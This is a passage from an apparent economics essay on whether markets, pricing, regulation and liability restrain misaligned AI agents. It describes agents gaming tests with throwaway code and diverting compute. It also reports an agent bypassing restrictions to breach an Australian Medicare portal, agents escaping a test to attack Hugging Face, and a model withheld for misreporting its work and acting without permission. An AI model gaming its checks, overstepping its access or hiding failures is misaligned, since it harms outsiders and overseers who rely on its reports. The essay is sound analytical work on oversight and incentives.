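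Smaller surprises of this kind are also familiar. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Her employers could ban the trick once they knew about it. With an AI system, the number of possible tricks may grow with its abilities, while the buyer gets no better at foreseeing them.

Collusion matters because it can undermine one of the best ways to deal with hidden effort, which is to compare agents. Suppose the restaurant owner hires two bookkeepers and gives 1,000 dollars to the one who does better. Equally careful bookkeepers are equally likely to win, and a careful one beats a careless one 90% of the time. Each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If both are careful, each gains 200 dollars on average after subtracting the cost of effort. But if they agree to be careless,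 each gains 500 dollars on average, and the owner can't detect the agreement by comparing their work.

AI agents may find the agreement easier to keep than human bookkeepers, who would each be tempted to break it. Hadfield and Koh note that agents which can read each other's source code may be able to cooperate in a situation like this even if they meet only once. They also report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in laboratory studies and in real markets. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early and never discover that undercutting would be profitable. Setting prices is a different job from searching invoices, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to have a copy of a system check that system's work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends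 the concern to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents, since each delegation adds another principal that can't see everything.

### What pay means for a system that somebody owns

The bookkeeper works carefully because the bonus is worth more than the effort. An AI system doesn't receive a wage, and Hadfield and Koh point out that it need not dislike work as most people do. Developers might be able to design its rewards so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring unnecessary. If they succeed, the fourth premise holds more easily for AI than for people, because an agent that doesn't mind effort needs no bonus and earns no rent.

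A developer uses training rewards to change the AI system itself, which an employer can't do to a bookkeeper, although people often describe these rewards as pay. Suppose a developer trains an AI system on the invoice searches and gives it 1 point for each success. Careful searches earn 0.8 points on average and careless ones 0.5, so training favours care, and doubling the points wouldn't change that. But careful searches take more computing time, and the developer may deduct points for it. If the deduction is 0.3 points, both kinds of search average 0.5 and training favours neither. If the deduction is larger, training favours carelessness. Hidden effort is therefore a problem here too, although nobody collects a rent.

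Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages in the models, because AI systems need it to run. An agency rent would then be extra computing power that a system uses for its own purposes. Pinter later modelled this kind of diversion. This assumes that the system has purposes of its own and can keep what it gains. A system that its owner switches off after each task has little chance to save. Hanson compared owned AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence. Both Hanson and Christiano think AI systems could grow rich only through agency rents.

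Dismissal is similarly uncertain as a punishment. A dismissed worker loses income, but when a provider withdraws an unpopular model, it is the provider that loses revenue. The model is affected only if its training has given it some tendency to avoid being replaced. That tendency would make the threat of dismissal effective, but it would also give the model a reason to hide its failures.

Customers can also overestimate how far an AI system works for them. *Of Models and Tin-Men*, a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson, includes an experiment with a simple online shopping task. According to a comment by one of the researchers under Hanson's post, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 changed its behaviour more depending on who had which information, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. The models are old, but the conflict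 is built into the business, because the provider trains the system before any customer hires it. The customer's instructions therefore have to compete with that training.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

If training takes the place of pay, the *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's behaviour, takes the place of the contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the two. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because nobody can think of everything, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Developers leave gaps in reward functions for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as an inherent part of the work rather than a sign of poor engineering.

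"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the difference between AI systems and human workers with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that the contract has implied terms and that breaking the vase could lead to docked pay, a bad reputation or guilt.

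Writing "avoid vases" into the reward function wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and take that prediction into account.

Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about vases, medicine and religion, so predicting what people will judge wrong is probably easier than making a system act on the prediction. Fines, lost wages and exclusion from future work are difficult to apply to an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think guilt and shame may have a closer equivalent, because developers could build in a penalty for actions that the system predicts people will judge wrong. The penalty would have to survive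 later training, which can change behaviour beyond the task being trained. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that, after developers trained it only to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

Gaps in the contract can also give a capable system a reason to withhold information that it expects would lead people to revise its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human advice could signal that it is well aligned, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from intervention. This would work only if the difference were large enough to deter a badly aligned system from asking too.

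The restaurant owner's agreement also has gaps. An AI bookkeeper that is rewarded for each overcharge it proves could alter an old delivery note to make an honest invoice look too high. A human bookkeeper wouldn't need a clause forbidding this. If the AI system alters the note and the supplier pays, the owner gets her 3,000 dollars and has good reason to hire the same system next year.

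## Whether prices restrain an AI agent that diverts resources

The restaurant owner can't discipline a bookkeeper whose forgery she never discovers. Prices might still partly discourage such misconduct, because they respond to how much useful work gets done, even if nobody finds out why it fell short. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this possibility with a general equilibrium model, in which wages and other prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. In the model, prices do discourage misconduct, but the risk that misconduct creates for everybody can cancel this effect.

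### A firm, its agent and a test score

Each firm in the model owns some computing capacity, *A*, and gives it to an AI agent. The agent puts *a* units into useful work and diverts the other *b* units to an unauthorised task. The owner then hires workers, and the firm produces goods with their labour and the useful capacity. In Pinter's main example, a software company's agent is supposed to develop good software cheaply, but it can also use computing time to pass performance tests with code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Success at the unauthorised task earns a *proxy score*, which the agent values and the owner does not. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The owner also has to take the agent's reward rule as given, unlike the restaurant owner, who could choose the bookkeeper's bonus.

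Real coding agents sometimes behave this way. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found that agents with access to the tests passed them by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo. The software library that the agents were supposed to deliver was missing or unused. In the model, an honest attempt at debugging that fails does not count as diversion.

Diversion can also harm other firms. After production, a common event occurs with probability *q* and leaves all workers and owners with only a fraction *ρ* of their income. The probability depends on *X*, the total capacity that agents divert across the economy:

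*q*(*X*) = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The share of profit that firms can expect to keep is then *m*(*X*) = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. If a loss has a 25% chance of happening and would leave people with a fifth of their income, *m* is 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.8.

Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case of agents harming a firm other than their own. Harm can also spread by accident through systems that many firms share. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they studied.

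### Scarcity against risk

The agent wants both profit for the firm and a high proxy score. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m*(*X*)*Π*(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b₀*),

where *Π* is the firm's profit before any common loss and *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score. The constant *b₀* determines how quickly the unauthorised task runs out of easy gains. Once the agent has diverted *b₀* units, another unit adds half as much to the score as the first did. If the agent diverts anything at all, its best choice satisfies

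*m*(*X*) × *Π_a* = *ψ*/(*b₀* + *b*).

*Π_a* is the marginal profit, the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score.

The table illustrates this with invented round numbers, not Pinter's own, setting *ψ* = 10 and *b₀* = 1.

| | Marginal profit | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Units diverted |
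|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Useful capacity becomes scarcer | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| A common loss becomes likelier | 2 | 0.8 | 5.25 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4 |

The agent initially diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. If marginal profit rises to 2.5, useful work is worth more and the agent diverts only 3. If marginal profit stays at 2 but firms expect to keep only 80% of it, useful work is worth 1.6 and the agent diverts 5.25. If both changes happen together, useful work is again worth 2, because 80% of 2.5 is 2, and the agent still diverts 4 units.

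When agents across the market divert more resources, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers at the current wage. The number of engineers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ them all again. Total profit falls, but an extra unit of useful capacity now earns more because the labour that goes with it is cheaper. Pinter calls this effect *price discipline*.

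Much of the restraint would exist even if wages stayed fixed, because each further unit of capacity adds less to a firm's output than the one before. With the production values in Pinter's one-sector examples, halving a single firm's useful capacity raises its marginal profit by 59%. If every firm's useful capacity halves, wages also fall by 13%, which brings the rise in marginal profit to 74%.

Automation could weaken the restraint that works through wages, because fewer tasks would need people. In one of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that require labour falls from 65% to 55%. Wages drop by about 11%, but diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work has become more valuable. The example keeps the amount of AI fixed. If automation led firms to install more AI, diversion could rise again.

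The risk effect depends on a higher risk of disaster reducing the reward for useful work but not the reward for gaming a test. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. If a disaster reduced both rewards in the same proportion, *m* would cancel out of the condition, and the agent in the third row of the table would go back to diverting 4 units. Agents would still divert capacity and endanger other firms, but the danger would no longer encourage them to divert more.

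### Two outcomes for the same economy

Because each agent's choice depends on what the others do, expectations can be self-fulfilling. In one example, each firm has 1 unit of capacity, *ψ* is 0.023 and a common loss would destroy 99% of income. If agents expect the others to divert little, they divert about 3% of capacity. The chance of a loss is then about 14%, firms expect to keep 86% of their profit, and useful work remains worthwhile.

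If agents expect a lot of diversion, they divert about 87%. Useful capacity is then so scarce that its marginal profit is about five times as high as in the good outcome. But a loss is almost certain and firms expect to keep only about 2% of their profit, so the higher marginal profit doesn't restrain the agents. They reach this outcome without coordinating, because each one responds sensibly to the risk that the others create. There is a third equilibrium at about 35%, but it is unstable because a small shift in expected diversion leads agents to shift their actual diversion further in the same direction.

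A small change in the agents' objective can have a large effect near the point where the good outcome disappears. In the same example, zero diversion is an equilibrium as long as *ψ* is no higher than 0.020, because a better test score isn't worth the lost profit. An agent can therefore have a misaligned objective without acting on it. As *ψ* rises further, diversion in the good outcome grows to about 15%. Just above 0.027, that outcome disappears, and in the only one left, agents divert about 90%. Pinter doesn't model how an economy moves between outcomes. But if agents kept expecting high diversion, cutting *ψ* back to 0.023 would not restore the good outcome. *ψ* would have to fall below about 0.017, where the bad outcome disappears.

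The bad outcome requires severe losses. Pinter proved that there is only one equilibrium whenever

*ξ*(1 − *ρ*)(*A* + *b₀*) / [4(1 − *γ*)] < 1,

where *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1%. The left side is 1.7 in the example. If a common loss destroyed half of income instead of 99%, it would be 0.86, and agents' expectations could no longer support two different outcomes.

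### Asking AI models for the numbers

To gauge realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to assess a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model answered three times. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

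With the AI models' central estimates, the economy has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These results offer limited reassurance, because the low diversion comes mostly from the models' own answers. The calculation adds only that common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

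The pessimistic answers lead to very different results. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, one of which implies a 68% chance of a common loss and another an 83% chance. Pinter could produce three equilibria by combining values from within the range of a single response, although no AI model proposed that combination.

It is hard to say how much weight the pessimistic answers deserve. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested AI models on population statistics and found that the true value fell outside their 95% intervals far more than 5% of the time. If the same is true here, the models' ranges understate the uncertainty. The models questioned here also disagreed about what counts as diversion. Some had in mind an agent that manipulates tests inside its own firm, while others included actions against systems that many firms share. They were also judging systems much like themselves,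 and even if they answered honestly, they may share the blind spots of the people who trained them.

Better numbers would have to come from records of how agents use their capacity. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research tasks and simulated GPUs, the chips that run AI experiments. Without help, the agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work that the answer needed and 22% on work that it didn't need, and left the chips idle for the other 26%. This waste isn't evidence of diversion, because an agent can waste time without pursuing any goal of its own. Telling the agents to finish faster or keep every chip busy didn't solve the problem, but software that combined prompts with fixed rules removed over 80% of the extra time. An owner who notices that about half of the capacity is producing nothing useful therefore can't conclude that the agent is gaming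 tests or needs better alignment, because a better tool may fix the problem.

### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

The model so far has given each firm a fixed amount of AI. When Pinter lets owners choose how much to install, they can install too much even though each correctly predicts how much its own agent will divert. Each owner treats wages and the common risk as given, since one small firm can't change either. But when all firms expand, they compete for the same engineers and bid up wages. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity. This makes a common loss more likely, which harms people directly and gives agents another reason to divert.

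In a numerical example, agents divert about a third of capacity. At the investment level firms choose, an extra unit of capacity reduces people's welfare by 0.200 and increases it by only 0.141. People would be best off with about 14% less AI. Roughly three quarters of this difference comes from the direct harm of making a common loss more likely, and about a fifth comes from higher wages. Most of the problem is therefore harm to others that no one is charged for, which economists would expect in any industry that endangers its neighbours.

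In a version of the model that runs over many periods, scarcity restrains the agents somewhat, but only after a common loss has made households poorer. A loss that destroys 20% of income leaves them with less to invest, so the next period begins with 20% less AI. Because useful capacity is scarcer, agents divert a smaller share of it, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The risk rises again as households rebuild.

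With two sectors, firms may install too little AI in one of them. In Pinter's example, the economy makes a final product from software and devices. The software agent diverts 61% of its capacity and the device agent only 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, useful software work pays better, and the software agent returns some of its diverted capacity to production. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas an extra unit of software capacity raises it by about 0.63. A small expansion in devices therefore makes people better off, but device makers have no reason to pay for an improvement in the software industry.

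The same holds for a charge on AI capacity. In this example, a small charge in the software sector raises welfare, while one in the device sector lowers it. Charging both sectors equally still helps a little. A charge equal to 10% of the average cost of adding capacity benefits people about as much as a 0.05% increase in consumption.

Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of the two agents' proxy weights. A small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14 of those. In the other 11, the extra production was worth more than the extra risk. The result also depends on other assumptions. If buyers can easily use devices in place of software, more devices no longer push up the price of software enough to discourage diversion. And if the device agent takes longer to run out of ways to game its tests, it may use most of the new capacity to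 game them. A regulator would have to know these details about each industry before setting different charges.

### Better checks and bigger controllers

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless code. In the model, verification lowers *ψ*. If better tests reduce *ψ* from 10 to 8 for the agent in the earlier table, and marginal profit stays at 2, the agent diverts 3 units instead of 4. But if every firm buys better tests, they all have more useful capacity, wages rise and marginal profit falls. If marginal profit falls to 1.8, the agent diverts about 3.4 units, so the change in prices undoes nearly half of the improvement.

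Owners may therefore buy too much or too little verification. Without a common risk, they buy slightly too much, because each overestimates what it will gain. A common risk can reverse this, because verification then also protects other firms. A clearer improvement is to move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Starting from the amounts owners would choose themselves, this leaves total spending about the same, reduces diversion and makes a common loss less likely. Useful production doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI.

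Many firms might also delegate control of their AI to the same outside provider, whose system then directs all their agents together. Such a controller is large enough to affect wages and the common risk, so its decisions account for both. Diversion becomes more attractive because it lowers the clients' wage bills, but less attractive because it endangers all their profits. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

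If diversion doesn't affect the risk, only the wage effect remains. When 40% of revenue goes to wages, a single controller for the whole economy behaves like a small agent with a proxy weight two thirds higher. The wage effect is also stronger than the risk effect under the AI models' central estimates of the risk, so Pinter's formula implies that concentration would increase diversion. Concentration would reduce diversion only if common losses were much more likely or more severe than those estimates suggest.

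### An agent that cares about profit

All of these results assume that the agent values its firm's profit. Pinter suggests that it might, because revenue pays for its computing budget. If the agent in the table cared about profit only a tenth as much, it would want to divert 49 units before marginal profit adjusted. If it didn't care at all, it would divert everything, whatever happened to wages and prices. The agent also has to know what useful work would earn, including how many workers the owner will hire. A system trained only to pass tests may have no reason to learn any of this. Prices can therefore restrain an agent only if training has already partly aligned it.

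Pinter also keeps the agent's objective fixed, whereas Ely and Szentes and Chassang let selection change what machines do. The average *ψ* will probably rise over the years if software firms keep the agents with the best test results and replace the rest, but it may fall if they keep the agents that earn the most. The model doesn't include this choice, because firms can't switch to a provider whose agents divert less. Pinter proposes adding competing providers as a next step.

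Compared with the other versions of the market argument, the model relies very little on anyone's judgement. Customers don't rate the agent, and the owner doesn't have to catch it gaming a test. Wages and prices change because the amount of useful work falls, and this changes what the agent gains from its next unit of capacity. This restraint could work where approval is a poor guide, such as in a task whose quality no single user can assess.

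However, the model assumes that firms earn money only from real output. The software company gets nothing extra for code that merely passes tests, so its buyers must somehow be paying for software that works. Suppose passing the tests also impresses buyers, and each diverted unit brings in 1.5 in sales. Diverting a unit would cost the firm only 0.5 in profit instead of 2, and the agent in the table would divert 19 units instead of 4. The owner would see little reason in the firm's accounts to object until the buyers found out that the software didn't work.

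## Safety that the customer does not pay for

The fifth premise of the market argument is that most of the harm an AI system causes falls on its buyer, who can respond by not buying. This is true of many everyday faults. If a coding assistant builds an online shop that crashes at checkout, the shopkeeper loses sales, complains and tries another company's assistant. But people who never bought the system can't stop buying it, even if it harms them more than it harms the buyer.

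But suppose the shopkeeper then sends an AI agent to collect the prices of every similar shop in the country. The agent requests pages from one small rival so fast that the rival's website stops working for an afternoon. The shopkeeper gets a complete price list and gives the agent five stars. The rival loses sales, but it isn't the AI provider's customer, so it can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Fear of losing repeat business can keep a provider honest about quality that its buyers eventually notice, but it doesn't protect the rival.

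Many faults fall between these two cases. An agent that deletes files without asking may delete its user's photographs or a stranger's database, so a provider that fixes this fault to please its users also protects the stranger. The premise is weakest for harms that buyers never feel and harms that they profit from, such as the hotel owner's fake reviews.

### A breach with no customer

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an agent by having it research public spending on medicine in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent could not at first get some of the information it requested. On 18 June it got around the restrictions, reached the internal systems behind a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to a server there. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*,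 it viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. It saw no individual medical or financial records, because the portal doesn't hold any.

The test was internal, so there was no customer to be dissatisfied with the agent. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was not involved in the task and depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while looking for misbehaviour by its models. It reported the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred, in an email to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. The company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

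The direct harm seems to have been small, so the case is not evidence that AI agents do great damage to outsiders. It is a hard case for the fifth premise because nobody could respond in the way people usually respond to bad service. Customers could still have reacted indirectly, for example if a government department held the breach against OpenAI when next buying software. But that pressure depends on publicity, which in this case began with OpenAI's own disclosure. A company that expects to lose customers over such reports has a reason to publish fewer of them.

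The Australian government could respond in other ways. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, and a task force is examining whether anyone broke the law and whether the law is suited to AI agents.

### Two companies and one safety measure

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar AI agents. A monitoring system that stops agents from breaking into other people's computers would cost each company 10 million dollars a year. It would save outsiders 50 million, and it would save that company's customers 4 million by preventing some accidents on their own machines.

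Alder can recover at most 4 million through higher prices, because the system is worth only that much to its customers. It would therefore lose 6 million by buying the system, whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so neither company buys. This is an equilibrium, although each system would have produced a net gain of 44 million (4 + 50 − 10).

The customers in the example know exactly what the monitoring system does and can switch companies at any time. If Alder's managers would like to buy the system out of conscience, stronger competition makes that harder, because a company with thin profits can't absorb a loss of 6 million for long.

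Even customers who care about outsiders usually won't pay more to protect them. The economist James Miller explains in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that one purchase has a negligible effect on the total harm, so a person who would prefer a market in which every company took care will still choose the cheaper product. If Alder's customers did care enough to pay another 6 million, Alder would buy the system.

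Outsiders could also pay for their own protection. If they offered Alder 7 million to buy the system, Alder would gain 1 million and the outsiders would gain 43 million. One of Miller's commenters suggests thinking about AI risk using the Coase theorem, which holds that bargaining can solve such problems when property rights are strong and negotiation costs are low. Bargaining is realistic between a bakery and the family next door, but Services Australia could hardly have bargained over the test, because it didn't know about it.

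A rule that binds both companies works better. If Alder and Birch must both buy the system, neither can undercut the other by leaving it out. Each company's customers pay up to 10 million more, which leaves them up to 6 million worse off after counting their own savings, and outsiders gain 100 million from the two systems together. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has argued for common standards on these grounds, saying that they would let developers keep building more capable models without putting the more careful developers at a disadvantage.

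### When the companies are among the victims

Miller strongly supports free markets but thinks they are probably leading humanity towards an uncontrollable superintelligence. He describes harms that are progressively harder for a market to handle. A noisy bakery can compensate its neighbours with free bread. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can measure the air and set limits. Pollution that spreads around the world requires agreement between governments, which is much harder to get. If polluting brings benefits now and does damage decades later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. Finally, experts may disagree about whether the pollution is harmful, and politicians may not understand how it works. Miller thinks the risk of human extinction from AI has all these features.

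A market can account for a harm that is years away. Miller points out that a homeowner will repair a roof due to fail in ten years, even if the house is for sale now, because buyers pay less for a house with a bad roof. In the same way, a company's share price can reflect a distant lawsuit, but it can't reflect extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages.

Extinction also differs from the earlier example because it would kill the owners of the AI companies too. Suppose the owners of each of the two companies receive $4 million of the $50 million saved by each monitoring system. The table shows the annual gain or loss for Alder's owners in millions of dollars.

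| | Birch buys | Birch doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Alder buys | 2 | −2 |
| Alder doesn't buy | 4 | 0 |

Each company would now rather they both bought a monitoring system than neither did. But each company's owners do better by not buying one, whether or not the other company buys. This is Miller's "true market failure", in which everyone may recognise the danger and be willing to give up wealth to reduce it, but competition keeps them racing.

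Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down. That could help in the second version of the example, where an agreement to buy would leave each company's owners 2 million better off, but not in the first, where it would cost each company 6 million. Even in the second version, each company would gain by breaking the agreement, as another commenter objected. Miller also concedes that colluding companies could become dangerously powerful.

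Another commenter asked why a chief executive who values survival would keep spending on more capable AI. A company can replace an employee who quits, but its chief executive controls the budget. If Alder's owners expected to save 7 million themselves, they would buy the system even if Birch never did. How companies behave may therefore depend a good deal on how much of the danger their leaders believe they share.

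### Has competition made AI safer anyway?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the race has helped, because pressure to release new models also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to draw out deception, sycophancy, sabotage, help with misuse and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made significant progress.

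Anthropic built Petri, and Jan Leike, the expert Rinehart quotes on its value, leads alignment research at Anthropic. One of the competitors therefore supplied both the test and the expert opinion on it. That doesn't make the results wrong, especially since they are also favourable to two of its rivals. But Rinehart gives no scores, so readers can't tell from the article how far misalignment fell or which kinds fell most.

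For the fifth premise, the kinds of harmful behaviour matter more than the total. Sycophancy and deception mostly hurt the user, so the market argument predicts that providers will reduce them once they can measure them. Misuse mostly hurts other people, and the user requesting it wants it. Suppose a model scores 10 for deceiving users and 10 for helping criminals, and a year later its deception score is 2 but its score for helping criminals is still 10. Its average has fallen by 40%, but other people are no safer.

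Leike describes the scores as something to "hill-climb on", meaning that developers can change a model step by step and keep whatever improves its score. This makes alignment easier to work on. But just as teachers whose pay depends on test results may teach only what is tested, a model may improve only in the situations the auditor invents.

It is also unclear whether competition caused the improvement. Rinehart calls Elon Musk's xAI "a different story altogether", although xAI competed in the same market. Researchers who worried about misalignment might have built Petri without any commercial pressure. Rinehart's argument is strongest for faults that make a model hard to sell, since a business won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent lies about what it has done.

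xAI also appears in the case for the other side. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reproduce a headline from July 2025. xAI had won a contract with the US Department of Defense while a version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. They argue that companies which cut corners often remain competitive, and give two older examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies paid large settlements, and both are still giants in their industries.

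Volkswagen's extra exhaust fumes were an externality, since everyone near the road breathed them, not just the driver. Boeing's victims were mostly passengers, whom airlines need to keep as customers but who couldn't inspect the software, so that case is closer to hidden quality. Neither example shows that cutting corners is profitable on average, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose companies that survived. Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the Lockerbie bombing, would have suggested the opposite. Still, the two examples are enough to refute the idea that a competitive market reliably removes reckless companies.

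Rinehart's deeper argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, halting development would prevent them from learning how to manage the danger. Events in July 2026 partly support this, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company responded by training its most advanced models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually try to break out so that it can find weaknesses. But some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Learning from mistakes also works only if people survive them, and Rinehart admits that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

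### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal's report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), says the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

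Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Developers want an agent to stay within its permissions but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at persisting. The Medicare agent also persisted when it met an obstacle, which shows how the two aims can conflict.

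The decision fits Rinehart's account in one respect, because OpenAI had alignment tests and acted on the results. It also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it.

Customer demand could explain much of it. Customers don't want an assistant that falsely claims to have backed up their files, and Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If so, this was ordinary quality control, like a car maker delaying a model with bad brakes. Serving users also happened to protect outsiders, whose systems an overeager agent might have entered.

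Regulators are also a plausible influence. Congress had not passed a law requiring such tests, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI's leaders therefore could not assume they were free to release whatever they liked. The announcement came days after the news of the Medicare breach, and one day before President Trump and the Speaker of the House were due to meet the heads of several AI companies.

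Researchers inside OpenAI raised the concerns, so internal worry certainly played some part, but its influence is hard to measure because all three explanations predict the same decision. A better test would be a safety measure that costs a company money and does not benefit its users.

Pauses in training come closer to being safety that the customer does not pay for. Customers do not use a model while it is still in training, and a pause makes them wait longer for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for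 AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

These pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of Miller, in which no company dares to slow down. But they were short, and they could still have had commercial motives, since another public escape would embarrass a company in front of its customers. OpenAI says that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and that it paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Altman warns in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* against letting competitive pressure push AI beyond what companies can understand and monitor. Companies that ask for rules to bind their rivals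 are acting as Alder would if its managers wanted to buy the monitoring system but feared that Birch wouldn't.

### Making companies pay for harm to others

*Liability*, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, puts a price on harm to outsiders that the market leaves out. If Alder had to compensate outsiders in full, it would lose 50 million a year without the monitoring system and only 6 million with it. Partial compensation can also make the system worth buying.

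| Share of outside harm that Alder expects to pay for | Net cost of buying the system | Cost of not buying it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million | 0 |
| 10% | 6 million | 5 million |
| 20% | 6 million | 10 million |
| All | 6 million | 50 million |

In general, if a measure costs *c*, saves customers *v* and saves outsiders *h*, liability makes it worth buying when the company expects to pay at least a share

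*s* = (*c* − *v*)/*h*

of the outside harm. Here that is 6/50, or 12%. The share can easily be lower in practice. If victims find out who harmed them half the time, and courts then award a fifth of the loss on average, Alder expects to pay for only 10% and doesn't buy the system.

Victims who can't trace the harm can't sue, so liability also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI exposed itself to legal trouble in Australia by reporting its own agent. Requiring companies to report incidents, with a penalty for silence larger than the likely damages, would remove the advantage of hiding them.

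Whether Alder pays also depends on the legal standard. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court that knew all the figures would find Alder careless for refusing to spend 10 million to prevent 54 million in harm. But the victim has to show what Alder could have done, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Under *strict liability*, Alder pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so the victim has less to prove.

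Strict liability can also discourage useful products. Suppose an AI system earns its provider 20 million and causes outsiders 30 million in harm that nobody knows how to prevent. It also brings outsiders 25 million in benefits, for example by finding security flaws in free software. The system does more good than harm, but a provider that had to pay for all the harm and couldn't charge for the benefits would lose 10 million and withdraw it.

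Compensation also barely penalizes near misses. Services Australia could probably claim little beyond the cost of its investigation, since no one lost any private data. But an agent that breaks into one government system by accident might do serious damage in another. If one breach in a hundred causes 100 million dollars in harm and the rest cause almost none, compensation will be trivial in 99 cases out of 100. A fine of 1 million dollars for every breach would impose the same average cost, and companies would start paying much sooner.

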